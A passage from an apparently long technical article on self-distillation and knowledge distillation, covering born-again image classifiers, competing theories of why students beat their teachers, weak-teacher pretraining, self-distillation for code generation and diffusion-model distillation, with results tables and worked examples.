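If α is 1, experts write about a cluster in proportion to how well they know it. If α is 0.8, they have at least a 20% chance of writing down a fact even when they know nothing about the subject. Accuracy improved as α rose from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts and a high α, the model answered nearly every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Generalization was much harder. Each expert knew one cluster of facts and made no errors, and each test question required two facts from different clusters. For example, to answer which award a film's screenwriter had received, one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew the award. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a Meta model with a billion parameters, on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both parts.

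Abreu and colleagues expected this to work because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. A model can memorize every two-step answer separately, or it can learn the single facts and a general way of linking them. Once there are more two-step examples than single facts, the second solution requires less storage, ignoring the fixed amount needed for the linking. It also applies to new combinations.

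The model answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly but only 34% of the new two-step questions. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have given about 20%. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

Accuracy rose above 60% when the model first wrote down the intermediate answer, such as the screenwriter's name. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing it down turns generalization into selection, because at least one expert knows the answer to each of the two steps.

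## Image classifiers retrained on their own predictions

The chess models could surpass their demonstrators because thousands of players made different mistakes. An image classifier that learns from another classifier has only one demonstrator, which gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same image. That demonstrator makes no random errors that a vote could remove, and researchers already score both networks on their most probable answer. Yet the student often scores higher than its teacher, even when the two networks have the same design.

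### Born-again networks

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) first trained image classifiers on correctly labeled photographs. For each classifier, they then trained a second network, the student, to reproduce the classifier's output probabilities on the same photographs. The student had the same design but new random starting values. They called the students born-again networks. The procedure is a form of self-distillation and can be repeated for several generations, with each student teaching the next.

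Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and a type of network called a DenseNet. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network misclassified. The researchers trained two students on each original teacher, from different random starting values, and used the second as the teacher for the next student.

| DenseNet | Teacher | First student | Second student | Next generation | Third generation |
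|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
| 90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| 80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |
| 80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.13 | 16.13 | – |

All eight direct students beat their teachers, by 0.64 to 1.30 points. The size of the gain is less certain, since a different random start halved it for the smallest network. Later generations improved further in some lines of students but not in others, and Furlanello and colleagues describe the gains as saturating after a few generations.

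The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Three of eight students did worse than their teachers, including DenseNet-80-120, whose error rose from 3.37% to 3.54%. That increase is 17 more mistakes on 10,000 test photographs and could easily be chance, but most of the improvements on CIFAR-10 were just as small.

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) provides better evidence that the effect is real. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ordinary networks of each of six designs and compared their average accuracy with that of a self-distilled network. On CIFAR-100, self-distillation added 1.5 to 2.2 points for every design, while ordinary networks of the same design typically differed by only a few tenths of a point.

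These students can outscore their teachers partly because the outputs they copy are much more accurate than the teachers' outputs on new photographs. A CIFAR teacher generally classifies all its training photographs correctly, since it learned from their labels. It gets 18% of new photographs wrong, but the student copies its outputs only on the training photographs, where the top answer is nearly always right. The student therefore receives essentially the same labels as its teacher did, along with the teacher's probabilities for the other classes. The ceiling argument would apply only if the student also matched the teacher on new photographs.

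Furlanello and colleagues' experiments with language models fit this explanation. They trained two small models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word. Self-distillation lowered perplexity from 71.87 to 68.56 in one model and from 80.05 to 76.97 in the other, but only when they also trained the student to predict the actual next word. The researchers suggest that the language models needed this because, unlike the classifiers, they were far from fitting their training data perfectly. For the DenseNets, adding the true labels to the loss reduced the average gain from 0.99 points to 0.61.

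### What the teacher's probabilities contribute

If the top answers are the same as the labels, the benefit must come from the rest of the teacher's output. For example, a teacher might give a photograph an 80% probability of being a leopard, 15% of being a tiger and 1% of being a sofa. The probabilities for the wrong classes indicate which classes resemble each other, and researchers call this information "dark knowledge".

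The teacher's confidence could also help in a simpler way, by giving ambiguous photographs less influence on the student than clear ones. The gradient on the student's score for a class is proportional to q − p, where q is the student's probability for that class and p is the target. An ordinary label always sets the target for the correct class to 1, whereas a teacher that is only 60% sure sets it to 0.6.

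Furlanello and colleagues tested the two ideas separately:

- **Confidence weighting.** The student learned from the ordinary labels, but each photograph counted in proportion to the teacher's highest probability. This kept the difference in influence and removed the wrong-class probabilities.
- **Permuted probabilities.** The student learned from the teacher's outputs after the researchers had shuffled the probabilities of all classes except the top one. This kept the teacher's confidence but destroyed the information about which classes are similar.

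Confidence weighting reduced the error by an average of 0.11 points across the four DenseNets, compared with 0.99 for ordinary self-distillation, and it made the largest network worse. Weighting alone therefore cannot explain most of the gain from self-distillation. Permuted probabilities reduced the error by 0.38 points on average and helped all four networks, so a student can benefit from a teacher without learning which classes are similar. But this was less than half of the gain from ordinary self-distillation, which suggests that similarity matters too. These proportions are rough, since two students of the same teacher could differ by 0.66 points.

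### Repeated fitting as regularization

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) offers a mathematical explanation. The explanation is easiest to follow in ridge regression, which fits a function to labels while penalizing complicated functions. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The labels can be split into independent patterns, or directions, each with a strength s. Strong directions are broad, smooth patterns, and weak ones are fine, irregular patterns. Ridge regression keeps a fraction of each:

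fraction kept = s / (s + λ)

If the model then learns from its own predictions, the same fraction applies again. After n fits with the same λ, the fraction is (s/(s + λ))ⁿ. With λ = 1, the fraction for a strong direction with s = 9 falls from 0.9 after the first fit to 0.81 after the second, while the fraction for a weak direction with s = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Suppose the true pattern lies entirely in the strong direction and has size 10, and label errors have added noise of size 4 in the weak direction. The squared error of each fit is the square of the missing signal plus the square of the remaining noise.

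| Fit | Signal kept | Noise kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher) | 9.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 + 4.00 = 5.00 |
| 2 (student) | 8.10 | 1.00 | 3.61 + 1.00 = 4.61 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 0.50 | 7.34 + 0.25 = 7.59 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 0.25 | 11.83 + 0.06 = 11.89 |

The student beats its teacher because it loses more noise than signal. By the third fit, little noise is left to remove, and the continuing loss of signal makes the model worse. The model is now underfitting, which means it is too simple for the data. If the weak direction had contained a real pattern instead of noise, even the first student would have been worse than its teacher.

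A single fit with λ raised to 3 would also reduce the weak direction to 0.25, but it would reduce the strong one to 0.75, compared with 0.81 after refitting. In this example, the best single fit with any λ has a squared error of 4.59, and the best pair of fits has 3.85.

Mobahi and colleagues analysed a more general version in which each fit must match its labels to within a fixed tolerance. The labels shrink with every round, so the effective λ grows, and eventually the model predicts zero everywhere. If each fit must match its labels exactly, λ is zero and every student is identical to its teacher.

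When they ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy again rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined as the rounds went on. The timing depends on the set-up, however. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020), accuracy on CIFAR-100 still generally trended upward over ten generations.

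The mathematics describes models that combine a fixed set of features, whereas neural networks learn their features during training. Allen-Zhu and Li self-distilled nine fixed-feature models on CIFAR-10, and only three improved. This is weaker evidence against regularization as a general explanation than it seems, for two reasons. They compared each self-distilled model with the best of ten ordinary ones, a harder standard than the average they used for neural networks. The theory also predicts that self-distillation does harm whenever the first fit was already smooth enough.

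### Label smoothing

Another explanation also treats the teacher as a source of regularization, but places the effect in the labels. Label smoothing is a common training technique that discourages overconfidence. Instead of a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it mixes in a small uniform probability for every class. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, pointed out that distillation with true labels has the same form:

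target = (1 − α) · true label + α · teacher's probabilities

Replacing the teacher's probabilities with 1/K for each of K classes gives ordinary label smoothing. If students improve because the targets are softer, even a poor teacher should help. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a teacher trained for only one pass through the CIFAR-100 training data, which classified 15.48% of test photographs correctly. It raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained teacher of the same design, with 75.87% accuracy, raised it only slightly more, to 71.05%.

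The student here is more than four times as accurate as its teacher because the true labels were still in the loss, not because it imitated the teacher. It would have scored 68.38% with no teacher. The experiment shows that most of the 2.67 points gained by adding the teacher did not require an accurate one.

Uniform smoothing is not the full explanation, though. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that distilled students did better than students trained with label smoothing alone. They also found that label smoothing could make a teacher more accurate but its students worse, which would be strange if a teacher helped only by providing smoother targets.

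Zhang and Sabuncu proposed that the amount of smoothing needs to vary between examples, so that an ambiguous photograph gets a softer target than a typical one. As they raised the temperature of a teacher's outputs, the targets kept getting softer on average, but the variation in confidence between photographs stopped growing beyond a temperature of about 2.5. The students' accuracy stopped improving at about the same point. This is only a correlation, but it fits Furlanello and colleagues' experiment with permuted probabilities, which kept each photograph's level of confidence and preserved part of the gain.

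### Mistakes in the labels

A student may remove some of the errors that its teacher learned from the data. If a few photographs of cats are labeled "dog", a teacher that fits smooth patterns will be less confident about them, because similar photographs are labeled "cat". Its probabilities then average over the conflicting labels, so a student trained on those probabilities receives a partly corrected dataset.

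Nagarajan and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels at random. Self-distillation then raised test accuracy by 2.9 points, from 69.8% to 72.7%, compared with a gain of 2.0 points for the same design on the original labels. The teacher had low confidence in the mislabelled photographs, and the student had even less.

This is denoising, although the errors come from the teacher's training data rather than from the teacher's own inconsistency. It also fits the ridge regression example, where regularization removes label noise. But Allen-Zhu and Li note that the standard CIFAR labels contain essentially no noise, so correcting label errors can hardly explain the gains on the original data.

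### Features the first network missed

Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that the student combines what two networks have learned. A network can recognize a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, and most photographs of cars show several of these. In a simplified version of their argument, each class has two features. In each class, 80% of the photographs show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% only the second.

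An ordinary network quickly learns one of the two features, and its random starting values determine which one. This feature is enough to classify 90% of the training photographs. The network then memorizes the remaining 10% individually and never learns the other feature. It classifies 90% of new photographs correctly.

The teacher's probabilities can reveal which feature it uses. Some headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, so a teacher that recognizes cats by their eyes will give a photograph with such headlights a small probability of being a cat. To reproduce that probability, the student has to learn the eye feature. It also learns a feature because of its own random start, and half the time this is the one the teacher missed. Half of such students therefore learn both features and classify every photograph correctly, which raises average accuracy from 90% to 95%. Allen-Zhu and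 Li proved that self-distillation roughly halves the error for a particular two-layer network and data of this kind.

They also looked for signs that real image data has this structure. In one test, they took the output of a middle layer of a trained network, discarded seven eighths of its channels, and trained new networks on the rest. A single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but the accuracy of several networks combined fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. The networks had apparently found different usable features in the data.

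Shuffling the wrong-class probabilities should prevent a student from learning the teacher's features in this way. The explanation therefore fits the part of the gain that disappeared in Furlanello and colleagues' experiment better than the part that remained. Nagarajan and colleagues also object that distillation can help linear models, which do not learn features, and that students on CIFAR-100 improved even when distillation started late in training, when a network has presumably learned most of its features.

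### An exaggerated habit of gradient descent

Nagarajan and colleagues instead studied gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. In linear regression, gradient descent learns strong directions faster than weak ones. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of a direction with strength s. For a student trained on the resulting predictions, the fraction learned is the teacher's fraction multiplied by the fraction from the student's own training.

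A teacher that stops training after learning 90% of a strong direction will have learned 44% of a direction one quarter as strong. A student that trains for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns 81% of the strong direction and 19% of the weak one. If the teacher had stopped at 81% of the strong direction, it would have learned 34% of the weak one. The student thus relies more heavily on strong directions than its teacher did at any comparable stage. Nagarajan and colleagues proved this for linear regression and observed the same tendency in small neural networks.

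The result resembles Mobahi and colleagues' theory but does not require an explicit penalty, so it is more relevant to ordinary training. It also predicts how students should differ from their teachers. On image data, students usually had even lower confidence than their teachers where the teachers' confidence was low.

Exaggerating a teacher's preferences does not always help. In six self-distillation experiments on text classification, accuracy rose once, stayed the same once and fell four times. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, accuracy stayed at 69.35%. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute such failures to teachers that have not fully learned their training data. The ImageNet teacher classified only 78% of its training photographs correctly, so its outputs were less accurate training targets than the true labels. The one text classifier that improved was also the only one whose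 teacher had perfect training accuracy.

In a direct test with two CIFAR-100 teachers, self-distillation helped with the one that fitted all the training data and hurt with the one that fitted only half. However, another student improved slightly with a teacher that had 89% training accuracy, so a perfect fit isn't always necessary.

### Better copies, lower scores

All these explanations require the student to differ from its teacher on new photographs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely students match their teachers (fidelity) and how accuracy changes as fidelity increases.

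In the first, easy case, a small teacher network learned to recognize handwritten digits from only 200 examples and reached about 85% accuracy. A student network of the same design then learned from the teacher's outputs on a far larger set of images. With enough images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate, as the ceiling argument predicts for a nearly exact copy.

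On CIFAR-100, the researchers used a larger network as the teacher for a student of the same design, and added up to 50,000 artificial photographs to the student's training data. The added photographs made the student agree with its teacher more often but also made it less accurate, which shrank its initial lead over the teacher. Even with the added photographs, the two networks agreed on fewer than 80% of test photographs.

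Copying the teacher more closely helped when the teacher was much better than the student could become alone. When the teacher was a combination of three networks, the student's accuracy rose along with its agreement with the teacher. A student gains from deviating only if it removes more errors than it introduces, and a strong teacher has fewer errors to remove.

The student had the same design as its teacher, so it had the capacity to match it. Stanton and colleagues attributed the mismatch mainly to the training procedure, which did not find the teacher's parameters or any others that worked as well. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training examples after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a blend of random values and the teacher's final parameters. A student still ended up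 far from its teacher when the teacher's parameters made up 25% of the blend, but reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%.

High agreement can also be misleading evidence of copying. Stanton and colleagues trained some students on a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. Two accurate networks agree on many photographs simply because both are right.

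### Weak teachers in language-model pretraining

A student can beat its teacher and still do worse than it would have without one. DenseNet-90-60 has an error of 17.69% when it learns from true labels. Furlanello and colleagues trained it on the outputs of weaker networks of another type. With a teacher whose error was 30.05%, the student's error was 24.93%, five points better than the teacher's but seven points worse than its own with true labels. With a better teacher, whose error was 19.08%, the student's error fell to 16.79%, lower than both the teacher's and its own with true labels.

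In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) compared the student with its own baseline in language-model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. They paired it with 24 teachers that had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They used a loss that combined the teacher's probabilities with the actual next token, and tried six weights for the teacher.

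A teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, reduced the student's perplexity by 1.0% on text like its training data and by 3.5% on other text. It also raised accuracy on 15 benchmarks by a relative 1.5%, or about 0.6 percentage points.

Some weaker teachers also helped, though less consistently. One with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised its student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3% but made perplexity slightly worse on both kinds of text. The accuracy gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because Lu and Liu report the best of the six weights for each measure, and two ordinary models with identical settings differed by about 0.5%. Same-size teachers improved perplexity more, and more consistently, across all four student sizes.

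Stronger teachers did not always improve the student more. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while the one with 8 billion raised it by only 2.8%. Lu and Liu suggest that the output of a much larger model can be a poor match for a small student.

The students would have had most of their lead over weak teachers without imitating them. In the example above, the weak teacher averaged 37.8% on the benchmarks. The student averaged roughly 40.6% with that teacher and would have averaged 40.1% without one. It was larger than the teacher and had trained on more text. Its loss also depended mostly on the actual next token, because the best weight for this teacher's probabilities was 0.2, the lowest that Lu and Liu tried. Training on a teacher's probabilities alone was generally worse than training on both.

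## Code models fine-tuned on their own unchecked output

The self-distilled image classifiers learned from photographs that their teachers had already classified correctly. In April 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple tried self-distillation on programming without any correct answers. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, they had language models write programs, then fine-tuned the same models on this output without checking whether the programs worked. One model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

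### How simple self-distillation works

The team took about 10,000 competitive programming problems, without their solutions, and put each model through four steps:

1. The model writes one answer to each problem at a chosen training temperature. For all but one of the six models (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B), a cut-off also excludes improbable choices at every token.
2. The researchers delete empty answers and one-line stubs. They keep everything else, right or wrong.
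3. They fine-tune the model on these answers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. The fine-tuned model takes the benchmark with its own evaluation temperature and cut-off.

The cut-off has two parts. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p then keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches p. For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct model, the training temperature was 1.6, k was 20 and p was 0.8.

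Without these settings, the model should learn nothing on average. If it samples at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, its training data follow exactly the probabilities p(y) that it already has. The average update is then

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

where ∇ stands for the direction in which training would change the model. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates cancel. A temperature of 1.6 and a cut-off change the distribution before training starts, which gives the student something to learn.

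The base model was evaluated on the benchmark at a temperature of 0.7, as its developers recommend. The student therefore learned from a modified version of its teacher rather than the version evaluated, so the ceiling argument does not rule out a higher score for the student.

### Results on six models

LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests and runs tests on each program a model writes to solve them. Version 6 has 131 problems from early 2025, and version 5 has 374 slightly older ones. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five does. In the table, "thinking" models reason at length before answering. All scores are percentages, and the last column gives the gain in percentage points.

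| Model | Pass@1, v6 | Pass@5, v6 | Pass@1 gain, v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 3.1 |

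All six models improved on both versions. With only 131 problems, a gain of two or three points for one model could be due to chance, but the gains of the two Qwen instruct models are too large to be explained that way.

The figure for GPT-OSS-20B on version 6 contains an error. The reported overall gain of 5.3 points is larger than the gain on easy (3.3), medium (−0.8) or hard problems (1.7), which is impossible if the overall and by-difficulty scores cover the same problems. The three groups together imply a gain of a little over one point.

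Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved by 15.3 points on hard problems, 14.2 on medium problems and 6.5 on easy ones. Both Qwen thinking models also improved most on hard problems, but the other three models did not.

For all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1. If the student had only learned to give its most common answer more often, its five attempts would have been more alike and pass@5 would have risen less. This result therefore differs from ChessFormer's, which came from taking a vote at a low temperature.

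The most important control was tuning the base model's temperature without training it. Across the temperatures Zhang and colleagues tried, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the student beat the best of these scores by 11.8 points. For the other Qwen models, the student's lead over the best-tuned base model was 5.8 points (4B-Instruct), 2.2 (4B-Thinking) and 1.1 (30B-Thinking). The researchers also searched for good training and evaluation settings on version 6 itself, which may somewhat exaggerate the gains there.

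### Positions with one right token and positions with several

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by a conflict between two kinds of position in a program. This short function checks whether two numbers in a list add up to a target:

```python
def has_pair(nums, target):
    seen = set()
    for n in nums:
        if target - n in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(n)
    return False
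```

After the first line, the model has several reasonable ways to continue. It could compare every pair of numbers, sort the list first, or store the numbers in a set, as here. The researchers call such a position a *fork*. After `if target - n in`, only `seen` makes sense, and they call this position a *lock*. Even at a lock, the model assigns some probability to wrong tokens, and one wrong token can break the program.

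A low temperature reduces mistakes at the locks but makes the model choose the same approach nearly every time. A high temperature lets it try other approaches but causes mistakes at the locks. One temperature applies to the whole program, so any choice is a compromise.

In an invented example, a program has one fork and 20 locks. At each lock, the right token has a 95% probability, and three wrong tokens have 3%, 1% and 1%. At the fork, five approaches have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 3% and 2%, and only the third is fast enough to pass the tests.

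| Sampling from the base model | Right token at a lock | Right approach at the fork | Program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 95% | 15% | 5.4% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.9% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Temperature 1.6 | 81.2% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 1.6, then a cut-off at 80% | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

In the last row, the right token at a lock reaches the 80% threshold alone, so the cut-off removes every wrong token. At the fork, it takes three approaches to reach the threshold, and the high temperature has made their probabilities more equal. The same rule therefore makes the distribution sharper at the locks and flatter at the fork.

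Training on such data has both effects at once. If S is the set of tokens that survive the cut-off at one position, the loss there splits exactly into two parts:

loss = − log(student's total probability for S) + cross-entropy within S

The first part lowers the probability of every token outside S, in proportion to its current probability. The second part trains the student to match the flattened probabilities inside S. After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gave less probability to unlikely tokens overall than it had before. But raising the evaluation temperature left more tokens after the cut-off in the trained model than in the base model, and spread the probability more evenly among them.

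*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026) applies the same distinction to mathematical reasoning, using a cut-off at 80% to separate fork-like positions from lock-like ones.

### Why training helps when sampling settings do not

The last row of the example describes both the training data and the base model sampled at temperature 1.6 with the same cut-off. A student that learned the training data perfectly would do no better than the base model sampled this way. The example shows why the modified distribution is better than the original, but not why training on it is necessary.

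Zhang and colleagues answer that training changes the probabilities before the evaluation settings are applied. They prove that applying temperature, top-k and top-p once, in any order, can only keep the base model's highest-ranked tokens and raise their probabilities to a common power. The student's tokens in effect go through this process twice, once in training and once in evaluation.

A small simulation shows that a second round can help. To succeed, a model has to choose correctly at a starting point, one fork and three locks. The right token at each lock has a probability of 75%. With the best single temperature, the base model succeeds 8.3% of the time. A student that fits its modified data perfectly succeeds 13.8% of the time, at a temperature about three times as high. With other evaluation cut-offs, the student's lead is as small as 1.4 percentage points.

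Someone could also apply both rounds to the base model without training it. If the base model then matched the student's score, that would confirm that the reshaped probabilities explain the gain, but if it scored lower, the training must have changed something else as well.

The experiments without a training cut-off suggest that fine-tuning did more than change the effective temperature. In theory, a student that perfectly learns data sampled at one temperature and is then sampled at another behaves like the base model sampled at the product of the two temperatures. In a series of shorter training runs, this product predicted pass@1 fairly well (R² = 0.75), and the best scores came when it was near 1.2. If this were the whole explanation, the base model would score just as well at a temperature of 1.2, but tuning its temperature had hardly helped. Adding a cut-off to the training data raised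 the best score in these runs to 49.7%, above every run without one.

### Training on gibberish

The researchers then deliberately made the training data bad by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 with no cut-off. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and some began as sensible Python before turning into a jumble of languages.

Fine-tuning on this data still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. These are the best results from 100 combinations of training length and evaluation temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the base model's pass@1. The gains depended on a cut-off during evaluation that removed the unlikely tokens training had left in place, and they disappeared at high evaluation temperatures.

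The model evidently did not need mostly correct programs to improve. But pass@1 rose less than half as much as it did with the standard procedure, and about 37% of the answers still contained reasoning followed by code. Those answers may have contributed much of the benefit.

The result is also hard to explain with the theory. The best student was evaluated at a temperature of 0.9, so if it fit its training distribution perfectly, it would behave like the base model at 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. Either the base model scores well at a setting the researchers missed, or the student differs from its training distribution in a helpful way, as the self-distilled image classifiers did.

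### Format, length and familiar problems

Fine-tuning may have taught the models to format their answers correctly. LiveCodeBench scores programs by running tests, so it doesn't reward attractive style, but a program fails if the benchmark can't extract it from the answer. However, formatting can explain only part of the improvement. Qwen3-30B-Instruct originally solved 84.5% of easy problems, so at most 15.5% of its easy answers can have failed because of their format. If the same share of its hard answers failed for this reason, fixing their format would raise its score on hard problems from 18.3% to about 21.7%, but the score rose to 33.6%. Formatting could explain more only if such failures were much more common on hard problems.

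Longer answers are a more serious possibility. An instruct model that learns to reason for longer before writing code may solve more problems, which would fit the finding that the Qwen instruct models gained more than the thinking models. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to about 128,000 tokens per problem but do not report answer lengths before and after training.

Self-distillation can change how long a model reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the teacher sees extra information about the problem. The student models reasoned more briefly and expressed less uncertainty, and their performance in mathematics fell by up to 40%. If the Apple students improved because they reasoned for longer, their ability would still be real, but their advantage over the base model would be smaller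 at an equal number of tokens.

The models' original training data may also have included some of the benchmark's problems. The Qwen models date from July 2025, after the newest problems appeared, so fine-tuning could have helped them recall solutions. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so its original training cannot have included the version 6 problems. It still gained 3.5 points on them, but that gain is too small to show whether recalled solutions explain Qwen's gains.

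Under all of these readings, most of the improvement must come from latent capability, because the base model wrote all of the training data except the problem statements. Where the researchers used a cut-off, it also removed some of the base model's inconsistent errors, which is a form of denoising.

### Losses outside competitive programming

Zhang and colleagues tested five of the models in other areas. AIME is a mathematics competition, HumanEval's shell version asks for short command-line programs, and CruxEval asks what a given program will output. The table gives percentages before and after training.

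| Model | AIME 2024 | HumanEval (shell) | CruxEval (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 5.9 → 10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 77.6 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 39.5 → 49.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 92.4 → 91.6 |

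The 30B models stayed within about two points of their original scores, but the smaller ones changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost almost 16 points on shell programs, twice what it had gained on LiveCodeBench v6. Llama's mathematics score fell to nearly zero because the model often wrote a block of code instead of a final number, so the fine-tuning did change the format of answers, at least in the weakest model.

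### Later experiments

Two later studies trained models on their own unfiltered answers and got different results. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained an earlier version of Qwen3-4B on its own answers to about 9,000 programming problems. The model then scored lower than before on both versions of LiveCodeBench. The same approach helped slightly in mathematics, raising scores from 59.3% to 62.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 41.0% on HMMT, another competition.

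The programming result shows that the method does not work reliably under all settings, but it is not a direct replication. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a looser cut-off of 0.95, so their data sharpened the probabilities where several next tokens were plausible, instead of flattening them. They also used a learning rate four times as high. A low training temperature does not always prevent a gain, since Llama improved when the Apple team also used 0.8.

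In the main experiment, the model checked its own answers and discarded those it judged wrong. Training on the remaining answers raised its LiveCodeBench scores from 45.1% to 49.0% on version 5 and from 37.5% to 41.9% on version 6. Filtering may therefore matter more when the sampling settings do not usefully reshape the distribution.

In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (September 2026), Light, Cui and colleagues compared simple self-distillation with other training methods. They used Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that edits files and runs commands to fix problems in real software projects. They sampled its training attempts at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, the one setting at which the model should learn nothing on average. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, still rose from 44.2% to 47.0%. Reinforcement learning, which used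 test results as a reward, reached 48.0%.

The gain from self-distillation is 14 problems and could be chance. If the gain is real, fork-and-lock reshaping cannot explain it. The updates cancel only when averaged over all the answers a model might give, so training on a limited sample can still change the model, for instance by making it more confident in the answers it happened to sample.

### Diffusion models that beat their teachers in fewer steps

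Discrete diffusion models, which don't write tokens from left to right, show a similar effect. The masked version starts with every token hidden and fills in many at each step. It chooses the tokens within a step independently, so they may not fit together. Using more steps reduces this problem but takes longer.

In *Beyond Single Tokens*, Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026) trained student models at Google DeepMind to match such teachers in far fewer steps. They measured image quality with FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower scores are better. On small photographs, a masked teacher scored 6.4 with 1,024 steps, while its student scored 5.3 with 16 steps and 3.5 with 64.

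For text, the researchers measured how strongly a reference language model would change if it trained on the generated text instead of real text. Lower scores are again better. The teacher scored 0.275 with 256 steps, and its student scored 0.236 with 16. Both were still much worse than the standard method, an ordinary language model, which scored 0.061.

Hoogeboom and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes the teacher spread its probability widely to cover everything in the data, while their distillation method moves the student towards the most likely outputs. The students' text was slightly less varied than the teacher's, which fits this explanation. The cut-off in simple self-distillation has a similar effect because it removes improbable tokens. But training also started from real images and texts with noise added, so the students had some information that did not come from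 their teachers.

The method's mathematical target is still the teacher's distribution, so the researchers expect that as a student takes more steps, its output will converge on the teacher's and its lead will disappear. Their measurements show only the beginning of this decline. On text, the student's score worsened from 0.225 with 32 steps to 0.231 with 64, while the masked image student was still improving at 64.

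## Students given more than the teacher's answers

The Apple team trained its models on answers that nobody had checked. Developers usually do more, such as discarding wrong answers, having a model rewrite good sources, or measuring how a teacher differs from an earlier version of itself. They often still call the result distillation. A student trained in one of these ways can outscore its teacher without contradicting the ceiling argument, because its training target is no longer the teacher's own output.

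### Phi-4 and GPT-4o

In December 2024, Microsoft released phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model. Its developers call OpenAI's larger GPT-4o its teacher. Earlier Phi models mostly reproduced a teacher's abilities, but *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reported that phi-4 clearly surpassed its teacher on science and mathematics questions. The table gives some of the scores, including phi-4's after fine-tuning but before preference training.

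| Benchmark | Phi-4, fine-tuned only | Phi-4, finished | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
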